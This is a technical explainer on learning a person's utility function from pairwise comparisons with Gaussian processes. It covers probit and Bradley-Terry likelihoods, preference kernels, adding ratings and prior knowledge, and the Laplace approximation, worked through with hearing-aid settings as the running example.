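# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons with Gaussian processes, for one user and for many

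## Pairwise comparisons, utility functions and Gaussian processes

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's past choices to predict their future ones. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two items a person prefers. A model uses these comparisons to estimate a utility function, an unobserved function $f$ that assigns higher numbers to items the person likes more. One family of models describes the uncertainty about $f$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

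Fitting a hearing aid is a typical case. The device has several adjustable parameters, and nobody knows beforehand which combination will suit a given wearer. An audiologist can play the same recording through two settings and ask which sounds better. The wearer can usually answer, but may not know how to score each setting out of ten. Listening tests take clinic time and people contradict themselves, so the problem is to estimate, from a modest number of unreliable answers, how much the wearer would like every possible setting, including untested ones.

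### What comparisons record and what they leave out

People use rating scales differently, so one judge's 3 may be another's 4. Comparisons avoid this because they need no scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with the same five experts covering each category of painting. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve comparisons for every rating, which could by itself have made the rankings more consistent, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. In a much smaller study with eight raters, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found that people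 judging how well captions matched images were on average faster, and agreed more, when they compared than when they rated.

Pairwise comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. A wearer who finds setting A slightly better than B gives the same answer as one who finds B unbearable. This matters whenever a gain in one place has to be weighed against a loss in another. For example, further training often improves a language model's responses to some prompts and worsens its responses to others, and whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how large the gains and losses are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, because comparisons leave out this information, no training method that uses only comparisons can always pick the model people would prefer overall.

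An obvious way to measure strength of preference is to ask for graded answers ("much better", "slightly better"). Strength of preference is necessary for making trade-offs but often not for ranking, and asking for grades may even make a ranking worse. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that discarding the grades and keeping only the direction of each answer can significantly improve the estimated ranking.

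Comparisons also don't determine a zero point for utility. Adding 5 to the utility of every hearing-aid setting leaves every comparison unchanged, so the audiologist cannot tell from the answers whether the wearer would rather not use the device at all, unless that is one of the options. To place the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5, Zhao and colleagues had to bring back ratings. They anchored the comparison-based ranking to the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

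### When a utility function exists

Write $x \succ y$ for "the person prefers $x$ to $y$". On a finite set of items, a utility function that reproduces the person's preferences exists exactly when those preferences meet two conditions, which Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, takes as the definition of a rational subject:

- Asymmetry: if $x \succ y$, then not $y \succ x$.
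- Negative transitivity: if $x \succ y$, then for any third item $z$, either $x \succ z$ or $z \succ y$ (or both).

Preferences can violate the second condition, negative transitivity, without being circular. Suppose a wearer cannot tell volume 5 from volume 4 or volume 6, but prefers 6 to 4. The wearer does not prefer 6 to 5, or 5 to 4, so negative transitivity would require that they not prefer 6 to 4 either.

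When both conditions hold, a suitable function is easy to construct. Let $u(x)$ be the number of items to which the person prefers $x$. If $x \succ y$, then $x$ beats everything that $y$ beats, and $y$ as well, so $u(x) > u(y)$. If $x$ does not beat $y$, then negative transitivity implies that $y$ beats everything that $x$ beats, so $u(x) \le u(y)$. The count therefore puts the items in the right order. (Infinite sets need further, topological conditions.)

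The square of the count and its exponential represent the same preferences as the count itself, as does any increasing transformation of a utility function. Economists therefore call such a utility ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values is meaningful, not the size of the gaps between them.

### Answers that vary

Real people fail these conditions all the time, if only because they answer the same question differently on different days. The standard remedy is random utility: the person has a stable utility for each item, but each act of judging adds some noise, and the item with the higher noisy value wins. The idea goes back to 1927 and the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, who was interested in such things as the excellence of handwriting. In the simplest of his five cases, every item's perceived value fluctuates independently with the same standard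 deviation $\sigma$, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, rising from 0 to 1, and the $\sqrt{2}$ reflects the fact that both items fluctuate. Models built on this formula have a probit likelihood. For a single judge, Thurstone did not regard the bell shape as an assumption about the mind. He defined the psychological scale as whatever spacing of the items would make the fluctuations Gaussian.

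The main alternative replaces $\Phi$ with the logistic function:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(A)-f(B))}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in the late 1920s for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen arguments that lead to it and lists uses from wine tasting to the development of large language models. The choice between the two formulas seldom matters much in practice. Bradley (1982) wrote in *Paired Comparisons* that they give very similar results.

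When choices are noisy, the size of the gap between two utilities affects the predictions, which it does not for a perfectly consistent person. If a wearer picks A over B in 76 trials out of 100, Thurstone's formula places A one noise standard deviation above B. If the count is 50 out of 100, the two are level. These gaps measure how reliably someone tells two items apart, which need not match how much the person cares, so noise only partly recovers the missing strength of preference.

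Bradley also reports a small taste test that shows why it matters whose utility a model estimates. Two judges each compared pork from pigs raised on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. In the pooled answers, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons. The diets looked about equally good because the judges had real but different preferences.

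In its basic form, either model has one free parameter per item, so it gives no estimate for an item that nobody has compared. This is inadequate for a hearing aid with thousands of possible settings. The model needs a way to use comparisons between settings the wearer has heard to estimate the wearer's preferences for the others.

### Gaussian processes

Before the wearer has answered anything, the utility of a single setting is unknown, and a modeller can treat it as a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If two settings are nearly identical, a wearer who likes one will probably like the other, so their utilities should tend to be high together or low together. Covariance measures this tendency. A joint Gaussian over several utilities is specified by a mean and variance for each utility and a covariance for each pair.

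A Gaussian process extends this to every item at once. Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams, in the textbook chapter *Regression* (2006), define it as a set of random variables, here the utilities of all the items, such that every finite selection of them is jointly Gaussian. Nobody has to write down an infinite table of covariances, because a formula called the kernel computes the covariance of any two utilities from the features of the two items. The kernel is where the modeller states which items are alike. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

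$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one has to travel before the utility can change much.

Take three hearing-aid settings that differ only in how far they boost high frequencies: A by 10 decibels, B by 12 and C by 20. With a length-scale of 4 decibels, the kernel gives these covariances:

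| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.88 | 1 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1 |

Suppose for a moment that someone could reveal the utility of A exactly, and that it was 1. The rules for Gaussians then give a new mean and variance for B:

$$\text{mean} = k(B,A)\,f(A) = 0.88, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - k(B,A)^2 = 0.22.$$

B is now probably good too, and its standard deviation has dropped from 1 to 0.47. C's mean moves only to 0.04, and its standard deviation hardly changes. These results depend on the length-scale. With a length-scale of 1 decibel, the covariance between A and B would be just 0.14, and the model would learn little about one from the other. With a length-scale of 20 decibels, even A and C would have a covariance of 0.88.

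A wearer never reveals a utility, of course, only an answer such as "A rather than C". Learning from answers takes three ingredients, which Bayes' rule connects:

$$p(f \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p(\text{answers} \mid f)\; p(f).$$

The prior $p(f)$, here the Gaussian process, is the distribution over utility functions before any answers arrive. The likelihood $p(\text{answers} \mid f)$ is the probability that a person with utility function $f$ would give the recorded answers, for instance by Thurstone's formula. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior, the distribution over utility functions given the answers. *Regression* illustrates the posterior with the thought experiment of drawing a great many functions from the prior and rejecting those that disagree with the data. If the answers contain no noise, the remaining functions are draws from the posterior.

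For the three settings, a single noise-free answer, "A rather than C", raises the chance that the wearer prefers B to C from 0.5 to 0.89, although the wearer has never heard B. If the three utilities were unrelated, the chance would still rise to 0.67, because C has lost a comparison. The rest of the rise comes from the high covariance between the utilities of A and B.

Benavoli works through a fuller example, in which a fictional Alice compares home temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. Her true utility has three peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing, so a straight line could not fit it. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model's prediction of whether she prefers 20 to 18 is still uncertain. After 40, it predicts with near certainty that she prefers 20, although she has never been asked about that pair. Measuring this uncertainty is one of the method's attractions,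 because it can help identify which questions are worth asking.

The model's weak point is its kernel. If a wearer's liking changes sharply between settings with similar parameter values, a long length-scale will make the model generalize too far from one setting to another, and it will make wrong predictions with high confidence.

### Instance preferences, label preferences and the origin of the method

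All the examples so far involve instance preferences, which are comparisons between two items. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of preferring "Star Wars" to "Gone with the Wind". A label preference is a comparison between two labels for the same item. For example, "sports" is a better label than "politics" for a news story about the Olympics. For instance preferences, the features describe each of the two items, and one utility function applies to all items. For label preferences, the features describe the item being labelled, and each label has its own utility function. The item can be a person, as when a model uses a traveller's age and occupation to predict whether they would rather take the train or the car.

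That 2005 paper was the first to put a Gaussian process prior on the utility function and learn it from pairwise comparisons. Before it, the usual approach was to train a large-margin classifier on pairs. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999) subtracted one item's features from the other's and looked for the weights that separated "first is better" from "second is better" by the widest gap. That computation grew with the number of pairs, and 100 items make 4,950 pairs.

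Herbrich and his co-authors noted in their closing discussion that Gaussian processes could replace the classifier, and Chu and Ghahramani worked out how. The unknowns in their method are the utilities of the distinct items, so 100 items mean 100 unknowns however many comparisons people make. The method also gives a probability with each prediction.

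## Setting up the model for one person

The data for one person consist of $n$ distinct items, each with its own features, and $m$ answers. We write answer $t$ as $v_t \succ u_t$, where $v_t$ is the item the person chose and $u_t$ is the one they passed over. The same item can appear in many answers. If a hearing-aid wearer answers 60 questions about 20 settings, $n$ is 20 and $m$ is 60.

The unknown utilities of the $n$ items form a vector $\mathbf{f}$. Under the Gaussian process prior, this vector has a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entries come from applying the kernel to each pair of items:

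$$p(\mathbf{f}) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{f}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}\right).$$

The kernel has its effect in the exponent. For example, settings A and B from before boost high frequencies by 10 and 12 decibels, and their utilities have a covariance of 0.88. The prior density is about 2,900 times higher when both utilities equal 1 than when one is 1 and the other is −1.

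### From utilities to answers

Chu and Ghahramani start from the rule for a perfectly consistent person, who chooses $v$ over $u$ with probability 1 if $f(v) \ge f(u)$ and with probability 0 otherwise. They then add independent Gaussian noise, $\delta_v$ and $\delta_u$, to the two utilities, each with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The person now chooses $v$ when

$$f(v)+\delta_v \;\ge\; f(u)+\delta_u, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta_u-\delta_v \;\le\; f(v)-f(u).$$

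The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of theirs. So $\delta_u-\delta_v$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the probability that it falls below the utility gap is

$$P(v \succ u \mid f) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v)-f(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's formula, with $f$ now a function of the items' features. With $\sigma = 1$, a utility gap of 3 gives the better item a 98% chance of winning. The likelihood of all $m$ answers is the product of $m$ such probabilities. Recent work still uses this prior and probit likelihood, including *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which develops methods for finding a person's favourite item through comparisons.

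Multiplying the terms assumes that the noise in each answer is independent. That is reasonable if the noise comes from the wearer's wavering attention, but wrong if it belongs to the item, as when a click spoils the only recording of one setting and counts against that setting in every comparison. Suppose three settings have equal utilities. The chance that the first beats both of the others is 1/4 if the noise is independent in each comparison, but 1/3 if each setting keeps one noise value throughout, because each setting is then equally likely to have the highest value.

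Benavoli shows how much this can matter with simulated comparisons of home temperatures. The simulation drew one noise value per temperature and used these values in generating 80 comparisons. The standard probit model fitted the noise as though it were real preference, and its error bars were far too narrow. A model with an explicit noise variable for each temperature avoided both problems. If each item appears in only one comparison, the two models are the same.

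### Other models of the answers

Chu and Ghahramani remark that the noise need not be Gaussian. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape, the probability of an answer is the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model. After rescaling, the logistic and probit curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, but the relative difference is large in the tails. An answer that goes against a utility gap of four times $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 under the probit and 1 in 900 under the matching logistic curve. A single accidental answer therefore distorts the estimated utilities more under the probit. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which introduces a dataset of judgments about the quality of compressed video, gives robustness to extreme scores as one reason for choosing the logistic form. The probit has the mathematical advantage that its exact posterior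 has a known form, a skewed relative of the Gaussian process, while the logistic posterior has none. In practice, people usually approximate the posterior in both cases.

Benavoli also treats two models without random noise. The first keeps the rule for a perfectly consistent person, so the posterior is the prior restricted to utility functions that agree with every answer. If a wearer says "A rather than B" one day and "B rather than A" the next, no utility function agrees with both answers and the posterior does not exist. The probit model allows such contradictions, and its likelihood approaches the consistent one as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, so Benavoli considers it acceptable even for people whose answers are known to be consistent.

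The second is a model of just noticeable differences, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1956. A person prefers $x$ to $y$ only when

$$f(x) > f(y) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference they can detect. This describes the wearer who cannot tell volume 5 from 4 or 6 but prefers 6 to 4: the utility gap exceeds $\delta$ for two steps of volume but not for one. The model suits experiments that let people reply "I can't tell", because those replies are informative too. They show that two utilities lie within $\delta$ of each other. If the experimenter insists on a choice, people will guess, and the probit model is the better description.

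### Treating pairs as the inputs

The probit likelihood depends on utilities only through their differences. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this to turn preference learning into a more familiar problem. They defined a function of two items,

$$g(x,y) = f(x) - f(y),$$

and worked with $g$ alone. Since $g$ is a difference of jointly Gaussian variables, it is a Gaussian process as well. Its mean is zero, so its covariance is the expected product of two differences:

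$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f(y))\,(f(x')-f(y'))\big] = k(x,x') + k(y,y') - k(x,y') - k(y,x').$$

This is the preference kernel. It measures how much the answer for one pair reveals about the answer for another. For the earlier settings A, B and C, it gives:

| | A vs B | B vs C | A vs C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vs B | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| B vs C | −0.03 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| A vs C | 0.21 | 1.70 | 1.91 |

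The gap between A and B has a small variance because the two settings are nearly alike. The A–C and B–C gaps have a correlation of 0.94, so the single answer "A rather than C" raised the probability of preferring B to C to 0.89.

Each pair gets the label $+1$ if the person prefers the first item and $-1$ if they prefer the second. After rescaling the utilities so that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$, the probability of a label $z$ is $\Phi(z\,g(x,y))$. This is the standard Gaussian process model for binary classification, with pairs as the inputs. Any software for that task can therefore learn preferences if it is given the preference kernel.

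Benavoli writes every pair with the winner first, so every label in the training data is $+1$. An ordinary classifier would learn from such data to predict $+1$ for every pair. The preference kernel prevents this by making $g(x,y)$ and $g(y,x)$ perfectly anticorrelated, so each $+1$ for a pair also counts as a $-1$ for the reversed pair.

The two formulations give the same predictions but differ in computing time. For $n$ items, working with utilities requires operations on an $n \times n$ matrix, while working with pairs requires a matrix with one row for each distinct pair. In both cases, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows. With 100 items and all 4,950 possible pairs, the second matrix has about 50 times as many rows, so the computation takes about 120,000 times as long. Working with pairs is faster when items rarely appear in more than one comparison. For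 example, thirty comparisons among 60 different items need a matrix with 60 rows for the utilities but only 30 for the pairs.

Chu and Ghahramani measured the difference on 201 medical documents, using between 100 and 1,000 comparisons of their relevance to a search query. The running time of their method, which works with utilities, barely depended on the number of comparisons. The running time of a large-margin classifier on pairs grew as the number of comparisons to the power 2.2, so ten times as many comparisons took about 160 times as long. The pair formulation can still be worth the extra time when it simplifies a larger model. A year after the first paper, Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used this formulation to build a model for many users in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*.

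The pair matrix has another peculiarity. In the table above, the third row is the sum of the first two, because

$$g(A,C) = g(A,B) + g(B,C)$$

for every utility function. A matrix with such a row is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. The same happens whenever the pairs form a loop, since the gaps around a loop must add up to zero. With 100 items, at most 99 of the 4,950 gaps can vary independently. Programs that try to invert the bare matrix will fail, and the usual remedy is to add a tiny constant to its diagonal. Formulas that add the noise variance to the diagonal do not need this.

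The singularity reflects a substantive assumption. The prior gives zero probability to any $g$ under which a person truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the model attributes all circular answers to noise. (Other kernels on pairs allow real cycles.)

### What comparisons cannot determine

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of utility, so shifting all utilities by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons. Adding a constant $c$ to the utility kernel is equivalent to adding a shared random shift with variance $c$ to all utilities. In the preference kernel, $c$ is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels. The constant "bias" term that many programs add to their kernels therefore has no effect on predictions about comparisons.

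Suppose a wearer has answered so many questions about A, B and C that the gaps between their utilities are known exactly. The standard deviation of each utility has fallen only from 1 to 0.72, and no further comparison will reduce it, because the remaining uncertainty is about the level the utilities share. A plot of estimated utilities with error bars can thus make a well-understood person look poorly understood. It is better to choose a reference item, such as the wearer's current setting, and plot how far each utility is above or below the reference item's utility.

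The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the utilities. Doubling both $\sigma$ and every utility leaves all the probabilities the same. Only the ratio of the spread of utilities to the noise affects the answers, so the modeller can fix either one. Chu and Ghahramani set the prior variance of each utility to 1 and estimate $\sigma$, while Houlsby and his co-authors write the same model with the noise fixed and let the kernel set the spread of utilities.

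The ratio has a concrete meaning. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, derive the probability that a comparison of two randomly chosen items agrees with their true order. If the prior treats the items' utilities as independent with standard deviation $s$, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

The answers are right 75% of the time when the utilities vary as much as the noise, and 90% of the time when they vary three times as much. Someone who knows roughly how reliable a wearer is can use the formula to choose a sensible starting value for $\sigma$.

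Under the probit model, comparisons can determine $f$ up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. They determine less under the consistent model, where any increasing transformation of $f$ fits equally well. However, the extra information comes from assuming Gaussian noise of equal size for every item. If a wearer is more erratic about loud settings than quiet ones, the difference in noise will show up in the fitted model as a difference in utility gaps.

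The missing scale makes it risky to compare different people's utilities. Suppose we fit the model to two wearers with the same fixed $\sigma$ and find that the first wearer's utilities span 1 unit and the second's span 4. The second wearer answers more consistently but does not necessarily care more, so a clinic choosing one setting for both would have no reason to give the second wearer's preferences four times the weight.

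### Adding ratings

Ratings can supply the missing level and scale. Suppose the wearer also scores some of the settings out of ten, and the model treats each score $r_i$ as the utility $f(x_i)$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$. Both kinds of answer then depend on the same function, and their likelihoods multiply:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v_t)-f(u_t)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\;\prod_{i}\mathcal{N}\!\left(r_i;\,f(x_i),\,\tau^2\right).$$

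Utilities and $\sigma$ are now in rating points. If the wearer consistently rates A at 7 and B at 5, and picks A in 92% of direct comparisons, the noise in each judgment is about one point. The prior mean should now be near the wearer's typical score instead of an arbitrary zero.

Different kinds of rating supply different parts of this information:

| Data | Fixes the level? | Fixes the scale? |
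|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | No | No |
| Comparisons and thumbs up or down | Yes | No |
| Comparisons and differences between scores | No | Yes |
| Comparisons and numerical scores | Yes | Yes |

Goldberger and Rudi model a thumbs up or down as a comparison with a fixed threshold, which places an item above or below that threshold but gives no unit of measurement. For a hearing aid, the question could be "Would you wear this?", and the threshold would separate the settings that are better than no device from those that are worse. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which concerns the training of language models, uses ratings in a way that gives a unit but no threshold. Its objective combines a Bradley-Terry term for each comparison with a squared penalty when the estimated utility gap differs from the gap between two ratings, so adding a constant to every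 rating has no effect.

Someone without ratings can still choose a convenient unit. *LEHA-CVQAD* defines one unit of video quality as the difference at which 75% of comparisons favour the better video.

Numerical values can also come from outside knowledge. In *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied how far a headset's cameras can be from the wearer's eyes before the wearer notices a distortion. When the cameras are not displaced, people asked to spot the distorted image can only guess, so the function being estimated must be zero there. The researchers added such facts as extra observations with a little Gaussian noise, which worked better in simulations than inventing yes-or-no answers to convey the same facts. Making the noise very small did not necessarily help, because the model then adapted too slowly to real answers. In another experiment,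 on robot gaits, adding people's ratings of how confident they were in their preferences improved the model. This result is more encouraging for graded answers than the finding in *When Less Is More* that discarding grades can improve a ranking, so the value of grades probably depends on the task and on how the model uses them.

Ratings are not always worth collecting. If the aim is only to pick the best items, their shared level is irrelevant. Goldberger and Rudi report that an early version of their method for choosing questions asked for too many ratings, because ratings reduced the uncertainty about every utility, including the part that had no bearing on which items were best. Using numerical scores also means assuming that a step from 3 to 4 means as much to the person as a step from 8 to 9.

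### Choosing a kernel

When the user has given few answers, the model's predictions about untested items depend mostly on the kernel. The simplest choice is the linear kernel, which multiplies two items' corresponding features and adds up the products, making utility a weighted sum of the features. Chu and Ghahramani used it for their medical documents, each with 576 features recording the words it contained. A linear utility can't peak in the middle of a feature's range, so the linear kernel would be a poor choice for volume, where both too little and too much are unpleasant. The Gaussian kernel allows peaks and requires only that utility change smoothly.

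A single length-scale is a crude setting when the features are of different kinds. A hearing aid might have one parameter in decibels and another in milliseconds, and a shared length-scale would treat one decibel as equal to one millisecond. The usual solution is to give each feature its own length-scale:

$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\!\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{2\ell_j^2}\right).$$

If $\ell_j$ is very large, even big changes in feature $j$ leave the covariance almost unchanged, so the feature has almost no effect on the model's predictions. Fitting the length-scales to the answers therefore shows which features matter to the person. This technique is called automatic relevance determination.

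Giving each feature its own length-scale means estimating more of them, 27 for a model with 27 features. Chu and Ghahramani compared separate length-scales with a single shared one on five datasets, using comparisons made from known numerical values rather than human judgments. Separate length-scales helped most clearly in predicting which of two Boston neighbourhoods had higher house prices. With 13 features and 700 training comparisons, they cut the error rate from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a chemical dataset with 27 features and only 100 comparisons, the error rate rose from 14.4% to 16.6%, though the results varied enough between trials that this may be chance. The other three datasets showed little difference. For a new wearer with 20 answers and a dozen parameters, one length-scale per group of similar parameters may be a sensible compromise.

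### Using earlier knowledge

The standard prior has mean zero everywhere, so before the first answer it favours no item over another. Any other constant mean would have the same effect, because the constant cancels in every comparison. With a mean that varies between items, the modeller can start from what is already known about people in general.

This can save a lot of time when each comparison takes a long time to collect. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, wanted to fit a self-driving car's style to its passenger, who has to sit through two drives to give one answer. In their setting, tuning more than three parameters took an impractical number of drives. They had recordings of people driving 22 laps of a test track in five styles, and used four of the styles to build a virtual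 decision-maker that preferred whichever simulated drive was more like the recordings. They kept the prior mean at zero and supplied the prior knowledge as 243 comparisons that the virtual decision-maker had made in advance.

Two precautions kept these comparisons from outweighing the passenger's answers. The researchers chose the pairs with the largest utility gaps from more than 4.8 million, which ruled out terrible driving styles but gave little information about which good one was best. They also gave the virtual answers a larger $\sigma$ than the passenger's. If a utility gap implies an 84% chance of a particular answer from the passenger, the same gap implies only a 58% chance from a virtual decision-maker whose $\sigma$ is five times larger, so a virtual answer that contradicts the passenger's has little influence.

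A year later, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, put the knowledge into the prior itself. They first fitted a Gaussian process to numerical scores, which measured how well simulated drives matched a model of many drivers. They then wrote the passenger's utility as that first function plus a correction $\delta(x)$, with its own Gaussian process prior of mean zero. If the first model predicts a utility of $\mu(x)$, the probability of an answer becomes

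$$P(v \succ u \mid \delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(v)+\delta(v)-\mu(u)-\delta(u)}{\sqrt{\omega^2+2\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the first model's prediction of the gap between $v$ and $u$. Where that model is unsure, $\omega$ is large and its prediction carries less weight. The comparisons only have to teach the model how this passenger differs from drivers in general.

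Both approaches did well in simulation. In one run of the 2025 experiment, the standard method needed about 60 rounds of comparisons to find a driving style as good as the one the informed method found in its first round. In the 2026 experiment, the standard method needed 10 to 15 rounds, or 20 to 30 drives, to match what the informed models achieved before the passenger had answered any questions. However, the simulated passengers' tastes came from recordings of real drivers, much like the prior knowledge. A passenger who wants a driving style that nobody uses would gain less from the prior and could need extra comparisons to overcome it.

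## Fitting the model and predicting new comparisons

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior distribution over the utilities. With comparisons, this posterior is not Gaussian, so we can't compute its mean and covariance with the standard formulas that apply to ratings with Gaussian noise. To fit the model, we either approximate the posterior with a Gaussian or draw samples from it.

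### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

Suppose a wearer compares two very different hearing-aid settings, $a$ and $b$, whose utilities $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are independent under the prior, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $\sigma^2 = \tfrac12$, so that $\sqrt2\,\sigma = 1$ and the wearer picks $a$ with probability $\Phi(g)$, where $g = f(a)-f(b)$. Before the wearer answers, $g$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

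When the wearer picks $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies the bell curve for $g$ by $\Phi(g)$, which is close to 0 for very negative gaps and close to 1 for large positive ones. This removes most of the left side of the bell and leaves the far right almost unchanged. The resulting curve is lopsided, with its peak at 0.77 and its mean at 0.92.

A rating of 7 out of 10 is evidence against both much higher and much lower utilities, whereas a win is evidence only against low ones. The posterior over the utility of a setting that has won all its comparisons therefore keeps a long upper tail, and this is often the setting people most want to know about.

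In such a small example we can calculate the predictions exactly. The chance that $a$ wins again is the prior probability of two wins divided by the prior probability of one, which is ½. Adding the noise to the gap gives a "noisy gap" for each answer, and $a$ wins when it is positive. The two noisy gaps each have variance 3 and share a covariance of 2, so their correlation is 2/3. Two Gaussian variables with mean 0 and correlation $c$ are both positive with probability $\tfrac14 + \arcsin(c)/2\pi$, so

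$$P(a \text{ wins again}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin(2/3)}{\pi} = 0.732.$$

A third setting, $c$, is one the wearer has not heard. Its utility has covariance 0.8 with that of $a$ and 0 with that of $b$. The noisy gap between $c$ and $b$ has a correlation of 0.6 with that between $a$ and $b$, so once $a$ has beaten $b$, $c$ beats $b$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(0.6)/\pi = 0.705$. The win raises $c$'s chance of beating $b$ nearly as much as it raises $a$'s chance of doing so again. No such simple formula exists for more than a few answers, but these two numbers are useful for checking the approximations.

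### The Laplace approximation

Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its highest point. To find that point, they minimised the negative logarithm of the posterior. Without its constant terms, this is

$$S(\mathbf f) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ln\Phi(z_t) + \tfrac12\,\mathbf f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf f, \qquad z_t = \frac{f(v_t)-f(u_t)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}.$$

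The first term is large when the recorded answers are improbable given the utilities. The second is large when the utilities are improbable under the prior, for example when two very similar settings have very different utilities.

Two quantities for each answer control the minimisation. Writing $\phi$ for the standard normal density, they are

$$\rho_t = \frac{\phi(z_t)}{\Phi(z_t)}, \qquad w_t = \rho_t\,(\rho_t + z_t).$$

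The first, $\rho_t$, is how strongly an answer pushes the winner's utility up and the loser's down. An answer that the current utilities predict well has little effect. For example, $\rho_t$ is 0.06 at $z_t = 2$, compared with 2.37 at $z_t = -2$, where the answer is a surprise. The second, $w_t$, is the curvature of $-\ln\Phi$ at $z_t$ and always lies between 0 and 1.

Because $w_t$ is positive, each answer contributes a term that curves upwards or is flat in every direction. The prior term curves upwards in every direction, so the sum $S$ is convex and has a single minimum. A method that keeps going downhill therefore cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum.

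The usual method is Newton's, which fits a quadratic to $S$ at the current point and jumps to the quadratic's minimum. It goes as follows:

1. Start with all utilities at 0.
2. Compute $z_t$, $\rho_t$ and $w_t$ for every answer.
3. Add up the pushes on each item in a vector $\mathbf b$. Answer $t$ contributes $+\rho_t/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)$ to its winner and $-\rho_t/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)$ to its loser.
4. Build the curvature matrix $\Lambda$. Answer $t$ adds $w_t/2\sigma^2$ to the diagonal entries of its two items and subtracts the same amount from the two entries that link them.
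5. Replace $\mathbf f$ with $(\Sigma^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}(\Lambda\mathbf f + \mathbf b)$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the utilities stop changing. (If a step makes $S$ larger, shorten it.)

If $\hat{\mathbf f}$ is the final vector and $\Lambda$ the curvature matrix there, the approximate posterior is

$$\mathbf f \mid \text{answers} \;\approx\; \mathcal N\!\left(\hat{\mathbf f},\; (\Sigma^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}\right).$$

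In the example, the first Newton step moves the gap between $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 0.70, and the second moves it to 0.765, where it stays. The utilities are then 0.383 and −0.383. Each has a variance of 0.77, down from 1, and their covariance has risen from 0 to 0.23. The covariance rises because the wearer's answer gives information about the gap between the two utilities but not about their average.

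### Predicting a new comparison

At the minimum, the pushes from the answers exactly balance the pull of the prior, so $\hat{\mathbf f} = \Sigma\mathbf b$. The same vector $\mathbf b$ gives the estimated utility of any other item $r$:

$$\mu_r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k(r,x_i)\,b_i.$$

So an untested setting gets a high estimate when it resembles settings with a large upward push. For $c$, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.383 = 0.306.

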